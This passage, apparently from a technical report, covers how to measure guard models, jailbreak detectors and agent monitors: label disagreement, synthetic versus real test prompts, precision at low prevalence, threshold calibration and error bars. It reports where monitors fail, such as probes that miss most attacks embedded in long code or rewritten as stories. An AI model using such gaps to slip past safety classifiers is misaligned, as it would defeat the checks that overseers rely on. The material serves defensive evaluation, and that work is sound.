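Lin and colleagues scored classifiers only on the prompts that people had labelled, but Artificial Analysis tested guard models on all 5,083 prompts in the test half of ToxicChat. Since Lin and colleagues split the data at random, over 2,000 of those prompts probably have labels from the filter. If a guard model correctly flags a toxic prompt among them, the result will be counted as a false positive.

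### Disagreement, missing context and privacy

Even careful annotators disagree about real prompts, and a high percentage of agreement can hide this when few prompts are harmful. The four researchers who labelled ToxicChat agreed on 96.1% of the 720 prompts in their trial, of which 7.2% were toxic. Two people who each labelled a random 7.2% of prompts as toxic would agree 86.6% of the time. If the 96.1% is an average over pairs of annotators, kappa is about 0.71, which is good but well short of perfect.

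To check their annotators, Markov and colleagues audit ten prompts in each category that annotators labelled undesired and ten to which the model assigned a probability above 50% of being undesired. They do not use random prompts, because an annotator who labelled everything safe would match the auditor on about 97% of them. Their method finds careless labelling with little work, but the auditor never sees harmful prompts that both the annotators and the model missed, so a test sample also needs some random checks.

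Some concepts are harder to label than others. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) labelled conversations as high-stakes or low-stakes by whether they might lead to significant harm. Pairs of annotators agreed on 78% of the examples overall, but on only 58% of those from Aya Redteaming, a multilingual set of prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. The researchers labelled 20 examples per dataset, so the 58% has a margin of error of 21 points. Many of the Aya prompts depend on cultural knowledge. One is a request for a funny story about sati, the historical practice of burning a widow with her husband's body.

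It is best to keep every annotator's label, not just the majority's, so that the tester can calculate the detection rate both on prompts that everyone called harmful and on all prompts that a majority did. If the classifier catches 90% of the first group and 70% of the second, many of its misses are on prompts that the annotators disagreed about.

Annotators may also disagree because they see too little context. ToxicChat contains only the first turn of each conversation. Among social-media posts, McKenzie and colleagues found false positives on fragments such as "What's the schedule?", which mean little on their own. In another of their datasets, an AI agent supplies stock prices. Looking up a price is normally routine, but it becomes high-stakes if a trading company acts on the answer. A reasonable procedure is to label each prompt twice, first with only the text that the classifier receives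 and then with the whole conversation and the system prompt. The share of labels that change roughly indicates how many errors the classifier could not have avoided.

The main model's reply cannot always replace this context. When Lin and colleagues included Vicuna's reply along with the prompt, their classifier's F1 on ToxicChat rose only from 72.1 to 72.6, less than the variation between training runs.

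Privacy limits who can do the labelling. Lin and colleagues labelled the prompts themselves instead of hiring crowd workers, removed the personal data they could identify, and required people to request access to the dataset. They also sent prompts to OpenAI's and Google's moderation tools, and considered this harmless. A company whose log contains customers' medical or legal documents might not be allowed to send prompts to another company's moderation tool, or to have another company's language model label them.

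Replacing names with placeholders can change a classifier's output, so it is best to run the classifier on the original text inside the system and give annotators a masked copy. Privacy also makes results hard to verify. Markov and colleagues could not release their production test set, so nobody outside OpenAI can check its labels.

### How classifiers trained on other data do on real prompts

The study by Markov and colleagues at OpenAI is old, but few others have compared public, synthetic and production training data so directly. They trained one classifier on about 90,000 public examples, a second on those plus 69,000 synthetic ones, and a third on all of that plus 60,000 labelled production prompts. They tested all three on about 5,500 production prompts. The scores are areas under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect and random guessing gives a score roughly equal to the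 share of harmful prompts in the test sample.

| Category | Public data | Plus synthetic | Plus production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.698 | 0.726 | 0.943 |
| Hateful content | 0.417 | 0.551 | 0.843 |
| Violence | 0.490 | 0.532 | 0.640 |
| Self-harm | 0.063 | 0.086 | 0.621 |

Synthetic examples improved the score in seven of the eight categories tested. Production prompts improved it in all eight, and the improvement was larger than with synthetic examples in seven. The comparison is biased towards production data because the test prompts came from the same traffic. Some scores may also be very noisy. Self-harm made up 0.09% of a random sample of that traffic, so the test set would have contained only about five cases unless OpenAI selected prompts to include more.

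Lin and colleagues trained the same small text classifier on several datasets and tested each version on ToxicChat. Training on ToxicChat itself gave an F1 of 72.1. The next best was 51.6, from a dataset of abuse directed at older chatbots. ToxiGen, whose statements come from a language model, gave 30.5. Jigsaw, a collection of online comments that people wrote to each other rather than to a chatbot, gave 28.4. So text written by people did not always transfer better than synthetic text.

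A classifier trained on real prompts from one system may still perform poorly on prompts from another. OpenAI's moderation service, which grew out of the work by Markov and colleagues, caught only 11.7% of the toxic prompts in ToxicChat at its default settings, though 84.3% of the prompts it flagged were toxic. Some of the misses will be due to a difference in policy, since ToxicChat counts jailbreaks as toxic and the service was not built to catch them.

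Training on synthetic data has transferred better in more recent work. McKenzie and colleagues trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B's activations for about 8,000 examples generated by GPT-4o. The examples varied in topic, tone, length and language, and the researchers removed those with words that gave the label away too easily. The probes had an AUC above 0.99 on other synthetic examples. On six outside datasets, their average AUC was about 0.92, close to that of language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters fine-tuned on the same data. A classifier based on word statistics did much worse on the outside datasets, so the probes must have learned more than vocabulary.

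The outside datasets only partly test performance on real prompts. One of them, ToolACE, is synthetic. The others include medical reports, doctor-patient conversations, and social media posts, which people did not write as prompts to an AI system. GPT-4o also labelled both the training and the test examples, and the researchers discarded those it classed as ambiguous. The remaining examples are easier to classify than real traffic, and a probe that had learned to reproduce GPT-4o's "high-stakes" labels would score well even where people disagree with them.

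At a false-positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes examples and the best language model caught 55%. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither could work alone where a false positive directly affects a user.

Adding just 32 labelled real examples from the outside datasets noticeably improved the probes. With 256 such examples, a probe trained on both the synthetic data and the real examples still did better than one trained on the real examples alone.

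Anthropic has used far more real traffic to test classifiers trained on synthetic data. The system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* ran in the background on production traffic for Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, and would have refused 0.05% of queries. Even if every refusal was a mistake, the false-positive rate would be about 0.05%, because harmful queries are rare. This is strong evidence that training on synthetic prompts need not lead to many false alarms.

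The paper compares the 0.05% with the 0.38% in *Constitutional Classifiers*. The older figure is much less precise because it comes from a net increase of about 19 refusals in 5,000 conversations. The newer paper also lists a refusal rate of 0.073% for a system of the older design, so most of the drop from 0.38% probably did not come from the new design. Two intermediate systems had lower rates than the final one, at 0.038% and 0.036%.

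A refusal rate counts only the queries the classifier flagged, so none of these figures measures how many harmful queries from ordinary users got through. Anthropic's evidence on detection comes from people it invited to attack the system. To estimate detection on real traffic, somebody would have to label a sample of the queries the classifier let through.

Google's work on Gemini has the same asymmetry. Kramár and colleagues measured false positives partly on real traffic with personal data removed, and took their training and test traffic from different Google products. But the attacks came from security experts or language models. The probe they selected flagged 0.7% of the short benign prompts and missed 8.6% of the short attacks. It missed 26% of the synthetic multi-turn attacks and 42% of the attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as part of a story.

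Its overall error of 2.6% looks much better because the formula weights a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. That weighting is defensible for a product with millions of harmless users, but a reader who saw only the 2.6% would not guess how many attacks got through.

The probe that averages over tokens missed 14% of the short attacks and 99% of the long ones. Kramár and colleagues made the long attacks by adding harmful requests to large collections of real code. Although the combination was artificial, it revealed a failure that a tester using only short prompts would not have found.

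For current guard models, the usual comparison is between ToxicChat and the mostly synthetic WildGuard test set. *RealGuard* (2026), which presents a new guard model, lists these F1 scores for three existing ones:

| Guard model | ToxicChat | WildGuard test set |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 54.0 | 76.6 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 51.2 | 74.1 |
| Roblox Guard 1.0 | 79.9 | 85.3 |

F1 depends on the share of harmful prompts, which is much larger in the WildGuard test set than among the real prompts. A classifier that catches 70% of harmful prompts and flags 5% of benign ones has an F1 of 80 if half the prompts are harmful, and 59 if 7% are. This difference could therefore account for most of the gap between Llama Guard's scores on synthetic and real prompts. Detection rates and false-positive rates for each dataset would be a better test than F1 of whether real prompts are much harder for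 Llama Guard.

Many of these comparisons come from companies with an interest in the result. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each tested their own classifiers on traffic that outsiders cannot inspect. Artificial Analysis describes its benchmark as independent but ran it in partnership with NVIDIA, which has several guard models in the comparison. It publishes the instructions it gave each model, so others can repeat the tests. Its headline score gives equal weight to three datasets, so XSTest's 450 hand-written prompts count as much as 5,083 prompts from ToxicChat. That choice would favour a vendor whose model does better on XSTest's contrasting pairs than on ToxicChat's chatbot traffic.

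Harsh and colleagues work for Domyn, an AI company, but none of the 14 models they ranked is Domyn's. However, the false-positive rates they report may be quite different from those for chatbot users, because all of their safe examples are web text from RealToxicityPrompts. They describe this text as "naturally occurring", but nobody wrote it for an AI system.

### Measuring realism with a classifier

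A tester who has some real prompts can also measure how closely a synthetic dataset resembles them. The method is to train a separate classifier to tell real prompts from synthetic ones:

1. Take equal numbers of real and synthetic prompts with the same safety label, and match them for language and topic.
2. Mask personal data in both sets in the same way, or the placeholders will give the real prompts away.
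3. Keep prompts from the same conversation or template together when dividing the data into a training part and a test part.
4. Train both a bag-of-words model and a fine-tuned language model, and record their accuracy on the test part.
5. Read the prompts that the classifier was most confident about, to find out what gave them away.

An accuracy of 50% means that the realism classifier cannot distinguish real prompts from synthetic ones. The best possible realism classifier has an accuracy of (1 + D)/2, where D is the largest difference, across all possible groups of prompts, between the share of real prompts and the share of synthetic prompts that fall into the group. The prompts that a safety classifier flags are one such group, so its flag rates on real and synthetic prompts differ by at most D.

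If the best possible classifier can tell synthetic harmful prompts from real ones with 55% accuracy, D is 0.10 and the safety classifier's detection rates on the two sets are within 10 percentage points of each other. If the accuracy is 80%, the rates could differ by up to 60 points, but they may also be the same, since the safety classifier might not respond to the features that distinguish the synthetic prompts. In practice, nobody has the best possible classifier, and a trained one gives only a minimum for D, so low accuracy is reassuring only if the tester has tried strong models.

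High accuracy in separating synthetic prompts from real ones does not by itself show a fault in the synthetic set, because two sets of real prompts can also be easy to tell apart, as Fomin's success in recognising 18 datasets suggests. The tester should therefore also train a classifier to separate two real sources, such as WildChat and the company's log. If that classifier reaches 90%, an accuracy of 92% in separating synthetic from real prompts is not alarming.

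The same problem affects simpler measures. McKenzie and colleagues compared the words in each outside dataset with those in their synthetic training data, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence

KL = sum over words w of P(w) × log(P(w)/Q(w))

where P(w) is the frequency of a word in the outside dataset and Q(w) its frequency in the training data. The result was 0.02 for other synthetic examples from the same generator and between 0.82 and 2.50 for the outside datasets. ToolACE scored 2.11, higher than most of the datasets of human text, although it is synthetic itself. The measure detects difference from the training data, which is not the same as realism.

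Markov and colleagues built a related comparison into their training. A part of their network called a domain critic gave each text a number and learned to make the average for public text as different as possible from the average for production text. The gap between the two averages measures how easily the network can distinguish public text from production text.

A realism classifier could also test whether synthetic prompts designed to look natural actually do. According to *HaloGuard 1.0*, synthetic moderation prompts tend to be too clean and too explicit, so its developers had their generator imitate the length, tone and vocabulary of existing prompts. Some of those existing prompts came from benchmarks, however, so the generated prompts may resemble other benchmarks more than what users write. Comparing them with both would show which they are closer to.

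The realism score is most useful when the tester combines it with safety results. Suppose a safety classifier catches 95% of the harmful synthetic prompts that the realism classifier confidently labels as synthetic, but only 70% of those it wrongly labels as real. The 70% figure is the better guess for real traffic, although the more realistic prompts may also be harder for other reasons. This comparison requires a realism classifier trained on harmful prompts, because a synthetic dataset with natural-looking benign prompts can still contain harmful prompts that no user would write. Most companies have plenty of real benign prompts but very few real harmful ones.

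## Estimating error rates in use from test results

To calculate how many correct and false flags to expect in use, a tester needs the detection rate and false-positive rate measured in testing, and the prevalence, which is the share of harmful prompts in the traffic.

### Precision when harm is rare

Let d be the detection rate, f the false-positive rate and p the prevalence. Of N prompts, p × N are harmful, and the classifier flags d × p × N of them. The other (1 − p) × N are benign, and it flags f × (1 − p) × N of those. Precision is the number of correct flags divided by the number of all flags, so N cancels out:

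precision = d × p / (d × p + f × (1 − p))

A classifier with a detection rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1% has a precision of 0.475/(0.475 + 0.005), or 99%, on a balanced test, where half the prompts are harmful (p = 0.5). If it screens one million prompts with the same error rates, and 0.1% of them are harmful, it correctly flags 950 of the 1,000 harmful prompts and wrongly flags 9,990 of the 999,000 benign ones. Its precision is then 950/10,940, or 8.7%.

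If the test was too easy and the classifier in use catches 70% of harmful prompts and wrongly flags 3% of harmless ones, it makes 700 correct flags and 29,970 false ones, so its precision is 2.3%.

| Prevalence | Precision at 95% detection, 1% false positives | Precision at 70% detection, 3% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.0% | 95.9% |
| 8% | 89.2% | 67.0% |
| 1% | 49.0% | 19.1% |
| 0.1% | 8.7% | 2.3% |

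To separate the effect of prevalence from the effect of worse error rates, it helps to divide the correct flags by the false ones:

correct flags / false flags = (d / f) × (p / (1 − p))

Moving from a balanced test to a prevalence of 0.1% divides the ratio of correct flags to false flags by 999. If the detection rate also falls from 95% to 70% and the false positive rate rises from 1% to 3%, the ratio is divided again by about four. Prevalence therefore explains most of the fall in precision from 99% to 2.3%, and it would lower precision even for a classifier that had learned no shortcuts. Artefacts, and anything else that makes real prompts harder, can account only for the factor of four. The change in error rates still adds 250 missed prompts and nearly 20,000 false flags per million prompts. On a balanced test it would lower precision by only three points, which is easy to overlook.

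Some benchmarks now report precision at a stated prevalence. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether a monitor can predict unethical actions by language models, uses 8%. It acknowledges that this is a rate of malicious user queries, used because no figure was available for models' own behaviour. *StepShield* (2026) calculates that its best detector of rogue AI agents, which catches 95.4% of rogue cases and wrongly flags 5.6% of the others, has a precision of 60% when 8.1% of cases are rogue. It calls this base rate realistic, but 8.1% is the share of rogue cases in its test set. If 0.1% of cases were rogue, the same detector's precision would be 1.7%.

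Whether low precision matters depends on what happens to flagged prompts. Sending 10,940 prompts per million to a second classifier adds little computation, but if every flag triggers a refusal, the system refuses 9,990 harmless requests per million. For half of all flags to be correct at a prevalence of 0.1%, a classifier that catches 95% of harmful prompts needs a false-positive rate of about 0.095%, close to the 0.1% limit that Anthropic set for its classifiers.

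### Why a threshold does not keep its false-positive rate

A developer usually sets a threshold by scoring a set of benign prompts and choosing the score that only a permitted share of them, say 1%, exceed. The false-positive rate will then be about 1% on similar prompts. But synthetic benign prompts are often shorter, tidier and more obviously harmless than real ones, so they tend to get lower scores. If 1% of the synthetic prompts score above 0.40 but 4% of real benign prompts do, a threshold of 0.40 produces four times as many false positives as planned.

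In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested five jailbreak detectors on four language models. Four of the detectors use the language model's internal signals, and the fifth measures how unusual the text is. They set each threshold on 200 prompts from Dolly, aiming for a 5% false positive rate. On benign prompts from WildChat, the false positive rate exceeded 5% in 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model. The MTK detector flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of ToxicChat's benign prompts, depending on the language model.

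Because only 200 prompts were used to set the threshold, chance could explain error rates up to about 9%, but most of the results were higher. For MTK and one other detector, part of the gap arises because Dolly also supplied some of the benign examples they use for comparison or training. Dolly is curated rather than synthetic, so the experiment does not measure what machine-written prompts would add.

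When Tehabsim and colleagues set MTK's threshold on ToxicChat prompts instead, its false-positive rate on other ToxicChat prompts was between 3.2% and 5.4%. But its detection rate fell. On Llama-2, the average over twelve families of jailbreak dropped from 96.5% to 57.0%. The threshold that gave the 96.5% average flagged 23.6% of ToxicChat's benign prompts.

AUC doesn't show this problem because it depends only on the ranking of the scores. Adding 0.2 to every score leaves AUC unchanged but pushes many benign prompts over a fixed threshold. AUC also includes performance at false-positive rates too high for any product. On Llama-2, MTK had an AUC of 0.942 for SAA, a type of attack that adds a suffix to a harmful request, but detected only 11.4% of SAA prompts. Loosening the threshold enough to catch all of them raised the false-positive rate from 5.4% to 7.6%. At a target of 1% false positives,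 none of the four detectors that use internal signals caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average, although their mean AUCs were as high as 0.962.

A threshold set on real prompts from one source may not give exactly the intended rate on real prompts from another. Tehabsim and colleagues found that thresholds transferred better between ToxicChat and WildChat than from Dolly to either, but still not exactly.

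### Choosing an operating point

Fomin reports results for the Llama probe at fixed thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, and at a third threshold that gives the same false-positive rate as Prompt Guard 2. The last two rows of the table below show what each threshold would mean for a million prompts that include 1,000 jailbreaks and no other attacks.

| | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.9 | Threshold matched to Prompt Guard 2 |
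|---|---|---|---|
| Benign prompts flagged | 6.8% | 3.7% | 0.4% |
| Jailbreaks caught | 71.2% | 59.5% | 20.4% |
| Indirect injections caught | 66.7% | 53.1% | 20.5% |
| False flags per million prompts | 67,932 | 36,963 | 3,996 |
| Precision | 1.0% | 1.6% | 4.9% |

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 avoids about 31,000 false flags but misses 117 more jailbreaks. Which threshold is better depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, and F1 on the benchmark is a poor guide to that choice. Fomin found that a threshold of 0.01 gave the best F1 over the whole collection. Nearly half of the prompts in the collection are malicious, so a low threshold reduces precision only a little there. In ordinary traffic, it would produce even more false flags than a threshold of 0.5.

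A company with its own log can set the threshold on real benign prompts:

1. Draw a random sample of users and take one prompt from each. Remove the harmful prompts.
2. Divide the rest into two halves.
3. Score the first half, and set the threshold at the value that the permitted share of prompts exceeds.
4. At that threshold, measure the false-positive rate on the second half and the detection rate on a set of harmful prompts.
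5. Repeat the procedure when the classifier, the product or its users change.

Labelling every prompt in the first step may be unnecessary. If 0.1% of the traffic is harmful, harmful prompts can make up at most about a tenth of the highest-scoring 1%, so leaving them in hardly affects a 1% target. But they could fill the highest-scoring 0.1% and push the threshold far too high, so for a 0.1% target someone has to read the highest-scoring prompts.

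The sample also has to be large enough to leave many prompts above the threshold. If k prompts exceed it, the margin of error for the false-positive rate is roughly 2/√k of the rate. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, used 10,000 benign WildChat prompts for a 1% target. That leaves 100 prompts above the threshold, so the margin is about a fifth of the rate, giving a range of 0.8% to 1.2%. *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (2026) describes thresholds set on 71 harmless robot instructions, with only one instruction above each threshold. Because these thresholds depend on the one or two highest scores, the paper also redraws the harmless set when calculating its confidence intervals.

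Finding no errors on the first test set can be misleading, even with a few hundred prompts. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) tested a text-similarity guardrail for AI agents whose threshold produced no false positives on 192 harmless replies. By the 3/n rule, the false-positive rate on similar replies should be below about 1.6%. With new templates and source formats, the guardrail flagged 7.8% of one model's harmless replies and 35.9% of another's.

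Guard models that answer "safe" or "unsafe" have no visible threshold to adjust. *TWGuard* (2026), which adapts a guard model to Taiwan, derives a score from the probability that the model assigns to the first token of its answer. This works less well for guard models that reason before answering. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) describes one whose scores were at 0 or 1 in 99.8% of cases, which left almost no room to tune a threshold. Limiting its false-positive rate to 1% reduced its detection rate to about a tenth of its previous level.

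### Reweighting the test results

A test set may contain the right kinds of prompts in the wrong proportions. Importance weighting corrects for this by giving each test prompt a weight:

w = share of such prompts in use / share of such prompts in the test set

estimated error rate = (w_1 × e_1 + w_2 × e_2 + … + w_n × e_n) / n

Here e is 1 if the classifier got the prompt wrong and 0 if it got it right. The tester does this separately for benign and harmful prompts.

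Fomin's results provide an example with two groups. At a threshold of 0.5, the probe flagged 17.4% of 10,000 Enron emails and 0.4% of 10,000 Dolly prompts, or 8.9% of the two groups together. Suppose a company's benign traffic is 10% emails and 90% prompts like Dolly's. An email then has a weight of 10/50 = 0.2 and a Dolly prompt has a weight of 90/50 = 1.8. The 1,740 flagged emails count as 348 and the 40 flagged Dolly prompts count as 72, so the estimated false-positive rate is 420/20,000, or 2.1%. For a company whose traffic is 80% emails, it is 14.0%. (Fomin trained a separate probe for each held-out dataset, so a single probe might have different rates.)

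The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for Gemini also flags prompts at very different rates for different users. It flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts, but 6.7% of harmless short questions about cybersecurity and 11.5% of harmless multi-turn conversations about it. This was partly deliberate, because when they chose the threshold, they gave a false alarm on ordinary traffic 25 times the weight of one on a harmless security question. A company that teaches cybersecurity would need different weights, and probably a different threshold.

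Importance weighting fails when the test set lacks a kind of prompt that occurs in use, because calculating the weight would require dividing by that kind's share of the test set, which is zero. The tester is likely to leave that kind out without noticing. Suppose 30% of the first company's benign traffic consists of conversations in which an assistant uses tools, and the test set has none. The other 70% contributes 0.7 × 2.1%, or about 1.5 points, to the overall rate. The tool conversations could add anything from 0 to 30 points, and weighting cannot narrow that range. When David and colleagues tested a similar probe on one set of harmless tool requests, it flagged 92.7% of them. If the company's tool conversations were flagged at the same rate, its overall rate would be about 29%.

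The method also assumes that prompts of the same kind are alike in the test and in use. Weighting can correct the share of prompts that are emails, but synthetic test emails may still be worded differently from real ones.

A tester who knows about an artefact can sometimes correct for it by weighting the test prompts. In the example of the stock phrase, 400 of 500 synthetic harmful prompts contained the phrase, and the rule caught only those. If 10% of real harmful prompts contain it, prompts with the phrase get a weight of 0.125 and prompts without it get 4.5. The weighted detection rate is then 400 × 0.125/500, which gives the correct 10%. This works because 100 of the test prompts lacked the phrase. If all 500 had contained it, the tester could not have used weighting to find out whether the rule catches harmful prompts without it.

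When prompts differ in many ways at once, a tester can take the weights from a realism classifier, giving more weight to prompts that look real. If the two sets are easy to tell apart, a few prompts get enormous weights. The effective sample size is

(w_1 + w_2 + … + w_n)² / (w_1² + w_2² + … + w_n²)

If 990 test prompts have a weight of 0.1 and ten have a weight of 90.1, the effective sample size is about 12, so the 1,000 prompts give an estimate only about as precise as 12 equally weighted prompts would.

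### Duplicates and error bars

The error bars on a detection rate depend on the number of harmful prompts in the test, not on the total number of prompts. The most common formula for a 95% interval, the rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, works badly when the rate is close to 100%. If a classifier catches 57 of 60 harmful prompts, the formula gives a range of 89.5% to 100.5%, which includes impossible values. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) tests several alternatives in simulations. One of the simplest, the Agresti-Coull interval, adds two successes and two failures before applying the formula. In this example, that gives 59 of 64 and a range of 85.6% to 98.8%.

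These formulas assume that every prompt provides independent evidence. If a classifier misjudges one prompt, it will probably misjudge a lightly edited copy too, so the copy adds little information. The design effect measures how much this inflates the variance of the result:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the average number of prompts in a group of near-duplicates, and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. If ρ is 0, the copies behave like unrelated prompts. If ρ is 1, the classifier gets each group entirely right or entirely wrong.

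If a test set has 520 prompts in groups of four, with a within-group correlation of ρ = 0.8, the design effect is 1 + 3 × 0.8 = 3.4 and the effective sample size is 520/3.4, or about 153. At an accuracy of 90%, the standard error is then √(0.9 × 0.1/153), or 2.4 points, compared with 1.3 points for 520 independent prompts. The 95% interval widens from about 87–93% to about 85–95%, so another classifier that scores 93% may not be better.

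Real design effects can be much larger. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, has about 45 questions for each underlying rule. Its design effect is about 40, which reduces the effective sample to about 130 and widens the margin of error from 1.2 to 7.5 points, too wide to separate its three leading models. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) notes that safety prompts have the same problem, because many come from a modest number of templates and families of paraphrases.

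The 500 published SAA prompts are an extreme case because they share one underlying request and differ mainly in their suffixes. This helps explain how a small change in the threshold could raise the share that MTK caught from 11.4% to 100%. Tehabsim and colleagues therefore built another set with 850 different requests. MTK caught 11.2% of those on Llama-2, so the low detection rate was not specific to one request, although all 850 prompts still use the same form of attack.

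A tester does not have to estimate ρ. After grouping near-duplicates, for instance by the similarity of their embeddings, the tester can use the clustered standard error from *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024):

SE_clustered = √(SE² + S/n²)

SE is the ordinary standard error. S is a sum over all ordered pairs of different prompts in the same group, where each pair adds the product of the two results' differences from the average. S is larger when the classifier tends to get prompts in the same group right or wrong together. Another option is to resample whole groups at random many times and measure how much the result varies. Anglin found that intervals from this method can still be too narrow when there are few groups.

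Even a correctly calculated confidence interval accounts only for random variation in which prompts were sampled from the test source. A classifier that is 90% accurate on synthetic prompts, plus or minus five points, could still be 60% accurate on real ones.

### What a test report should state

For readers to estimate error rates in their own systems, a test report needs to include:

- the source of the prompts and the dates when people or models wrote them
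- the labelling policy, and who or what applied it
- the number of harmful and benign prompts from each source
- the detection rate and false-positive rate for each source
- the threshold, and the prompts used to set it
- a confidence interval for each rate, with the number of groups as well as prompts
- any known overlap with the classifier's training data, or a statement that nobody checked

It should also be clear what each figure counts. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* gives the example of Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which lists four harmful cases among 328 prompts. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, so readers cannot work out what share of the 1,640 responses was harmful.

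Among published comparisons, Artificial Analysis discloses a good deal of this detail, while IBM Research's news post about the GuardBench leaderboard, *IBM's safety checkers top a new AI benchmark*, discloses little. The table compares both with the study by Tehabsim and colleagues.

| | Artificial Analysis | IBM Research | Tehabsim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of prompts | Three named datasets, with years of publication | 40 datasets, not named | Named datasets |
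| Class shares | For two of the three datasets | No | Benign prompts and attacks tested separately |
| Results per source | Yes | No, one average per model | Yes, and per type of attack |
| Thresholds | No | No | Yes |
| Intervals | No | No | Yes |
| Overlap with training data | No | No | Removed between calibration and test prompts |

Artificial Analysis publishes recall and specificity, which is the share of benign prompts that a model allows. Subtracting specificity from 100% gives the false-positive rate, so a reader can calculate precision at any prevalence, which isn't possible from the headline F1. All three datasets date from 2023 or 2024, before many of the models in the comparison, so the missing information about training data matters. Developers' own documents often omit it too, including Protect AI's model card and the Qwen3Guard report.

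An IBM Research post reports that the top four Granite Guardian models each scored 85% or 86% on GuardBench, while the best model from another company scored 82%. The post does not explain what the percentages measure. It quotes an IBM researcher who was pleased with the results on benchmarks the team "hadn't tested them on", but this does not rule out that the models were trained on those datasets. The post also gives no confidence intervals or results for each dataset, so a reader cannot tell whether the four-point lead would hold on other prompts.

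## Reducing artefacts in the data and in the classifier

A developer who finds artefacts can fix the test or the classifier. Fixing the test does not change the classifier, but it makes the score more meaningful and usually lower. A fix to the classifier should make it rely less on shortcuts, and the developer can check this by seeing whether it scores better on prompts that were not used in the fix.

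A developer who makes the same repair to the training data and the test data cannot tell whether the classifier has stopped relying on the artefact or has only learned to recognise the repaired examples. Li and Liu's injection detector has this problem, because its harmless training sentences and its test sentences were generated with the same instruction.

### Changing how prompts are collected

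Merging near-duplicates is the easiest repair. In a test, each group of copies then counts once, and in training, a template with 50 variants no longer outweighs 49 other requests. Removing data can lower accuracy, but the loss can be small. In *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020) trained a language model on a random sixth of the sentence-pair dataset SNLI, and its accuracy fell from 92.6% to 88.3%. Removing copies should lower accuracy less than removing examples at random. Groups that contain both labels should stay unmerged if the contrast is deliberate.

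Merging can also make a left-out dataset harder to classify. In Fomin's collection, several benign datasets share prompts, so when one is left out, copies of some of its prompts remain in the training data. Fomin expects that removing the copies would, if anything, widen the gap between ordinary cross-validation and leave-one-dataset-out testing.

If every source contains both classes in similar proportions, the source no longer predicts the label. For the password attacks in Mosscap, a developer could put the same system prompt in front of thousands of ordinary questions. For LLMail's attacks, they could add harmless emails in the same layout. Markov and colleagues at OpenAI had this problem when their moderation model gave high hate scores to text containing "#", probably because many of its hateful examples came from academic collections of tweets. They adjusted the mix of text types and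 added synthetic examples. Balancing the sources doesn't completely solve the problem, though, because Fomin found large gaps even on datasets that contain both classes.

Producing harmful and benign prompts by the same process also helps. When McKenzie and colleagues asked GPT-4o directly for high-stakes and low-stakes messages, certain words revealed the label. They then had GPT-4o invent situations before writing messages for each one. Markov and colleagues filled a template with random ingredients, such as the narrator, the type of text and an unrelated word like "camera", and banned the phrase "self-harm" from the result. Such a template removes artefacts only if the benign examples are generated from it too.

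*Unified Multi-Task Learning & Model Fusion for Efficient Language Model Guardrailing* (2025) describes a generator that writes safe and unsafe prompts from one written policy and then rechecks its own labels. For public benchmarks that come with training data, the generator is also given some of the benchmark's unsafe prompts. This probably raises the score on that benchmark, but it also copies the benchmark's patterns into the training data, so the score is weaker evidence of how well the classifier handles other prompts.

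Using several generators dilutes the habits of each one. For example, the stock phrase appeared in 80% of harmful prompts and 5% of benign ones. If only one of four generators has this habit, and the others use the phrase in 5% of their prompts of either class, it appears in about 24% of all harmful prompts, and a rule that flags it has a balanced accuracy of 59% instead of 87.5%. But each generator has to write both classes, or the classifier can infer the label by recognising the generator. Leaving out one generator at a time shows whether the classifier still depends on the generators' habits.

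More elaborate data generation takes more resources, so it should be compared with a simpler method. *Fence* (2026) describes a control that trains the same models on data from a full pipeline and on data from a single pass through the generator, while keeping the data distribution the same.

Developers can also add edited pairs to the training data, which are examples that differ by a few words but have different labels. An early version of OpenAI's model classified the phrase "black women" as hateful. Markov and colleagues wrote templates such as "[subject] is selfish" and filled the blank with either a group of people or an object, such as "black blanket", so that neither the insult nor the word "black" was enough to predict the label. Synthetic data that included such pairs improved OpenAI's detection of hateful content on production prompts. The experiment had no control with as many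 unpaired examples, so part of the gain may have come from having more data.

More data does not always help, however. Markov and colleagues also generated twice as many synthetic examples as they had in their labelled training set, and copied the labels from the generation instructions or from the example texts in those instructions. Adding these examples made the model worse. They suspect that wrong labels among these examples harmed the model's performance because it already had plenty of good data.

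### Adversarial filtering

All of these repairs require someone to have noticed the artefact or at least its source. AFLite, an algorithm that *WinoGrande* (2019) introduced, removes examples whose labels are easy to predict, whatever the reason. It works as follows:

1. Fine-tune a language model on a small part of the dataset and discard that part. For SNLI, Le Bras and colleagues used 10%.
2. Use the model to turn each remaining example into a vector.
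3. Split the examples at random into two parts. Fit a simple linear classifier to the vectors in one part and predict the labels in the other. Repeat this with many random splits.
4. Calculate each example's predictability score, the share of these predictions that were correct. An example that the classifiers got right in 19 of 20 attempts scores 0.95.
5. Remove the examples with the highest scores, up to a fixed number per round, as long as they reach a chosen threshold.
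6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until too few examples reach the threshold or the dataset has shrunk to its target size.

AFLite is based on the idea that if a simple classifier trained on other examples can reliably predict an example's label, the label probably follows a pattern that runs through the dataset. That pattern may be an artefact, but it may also be sound evidence for the label. In a safety dataset, AFLite could remove plain requests for bomb-making instructions because the word "bomb" makes them easy to classify.

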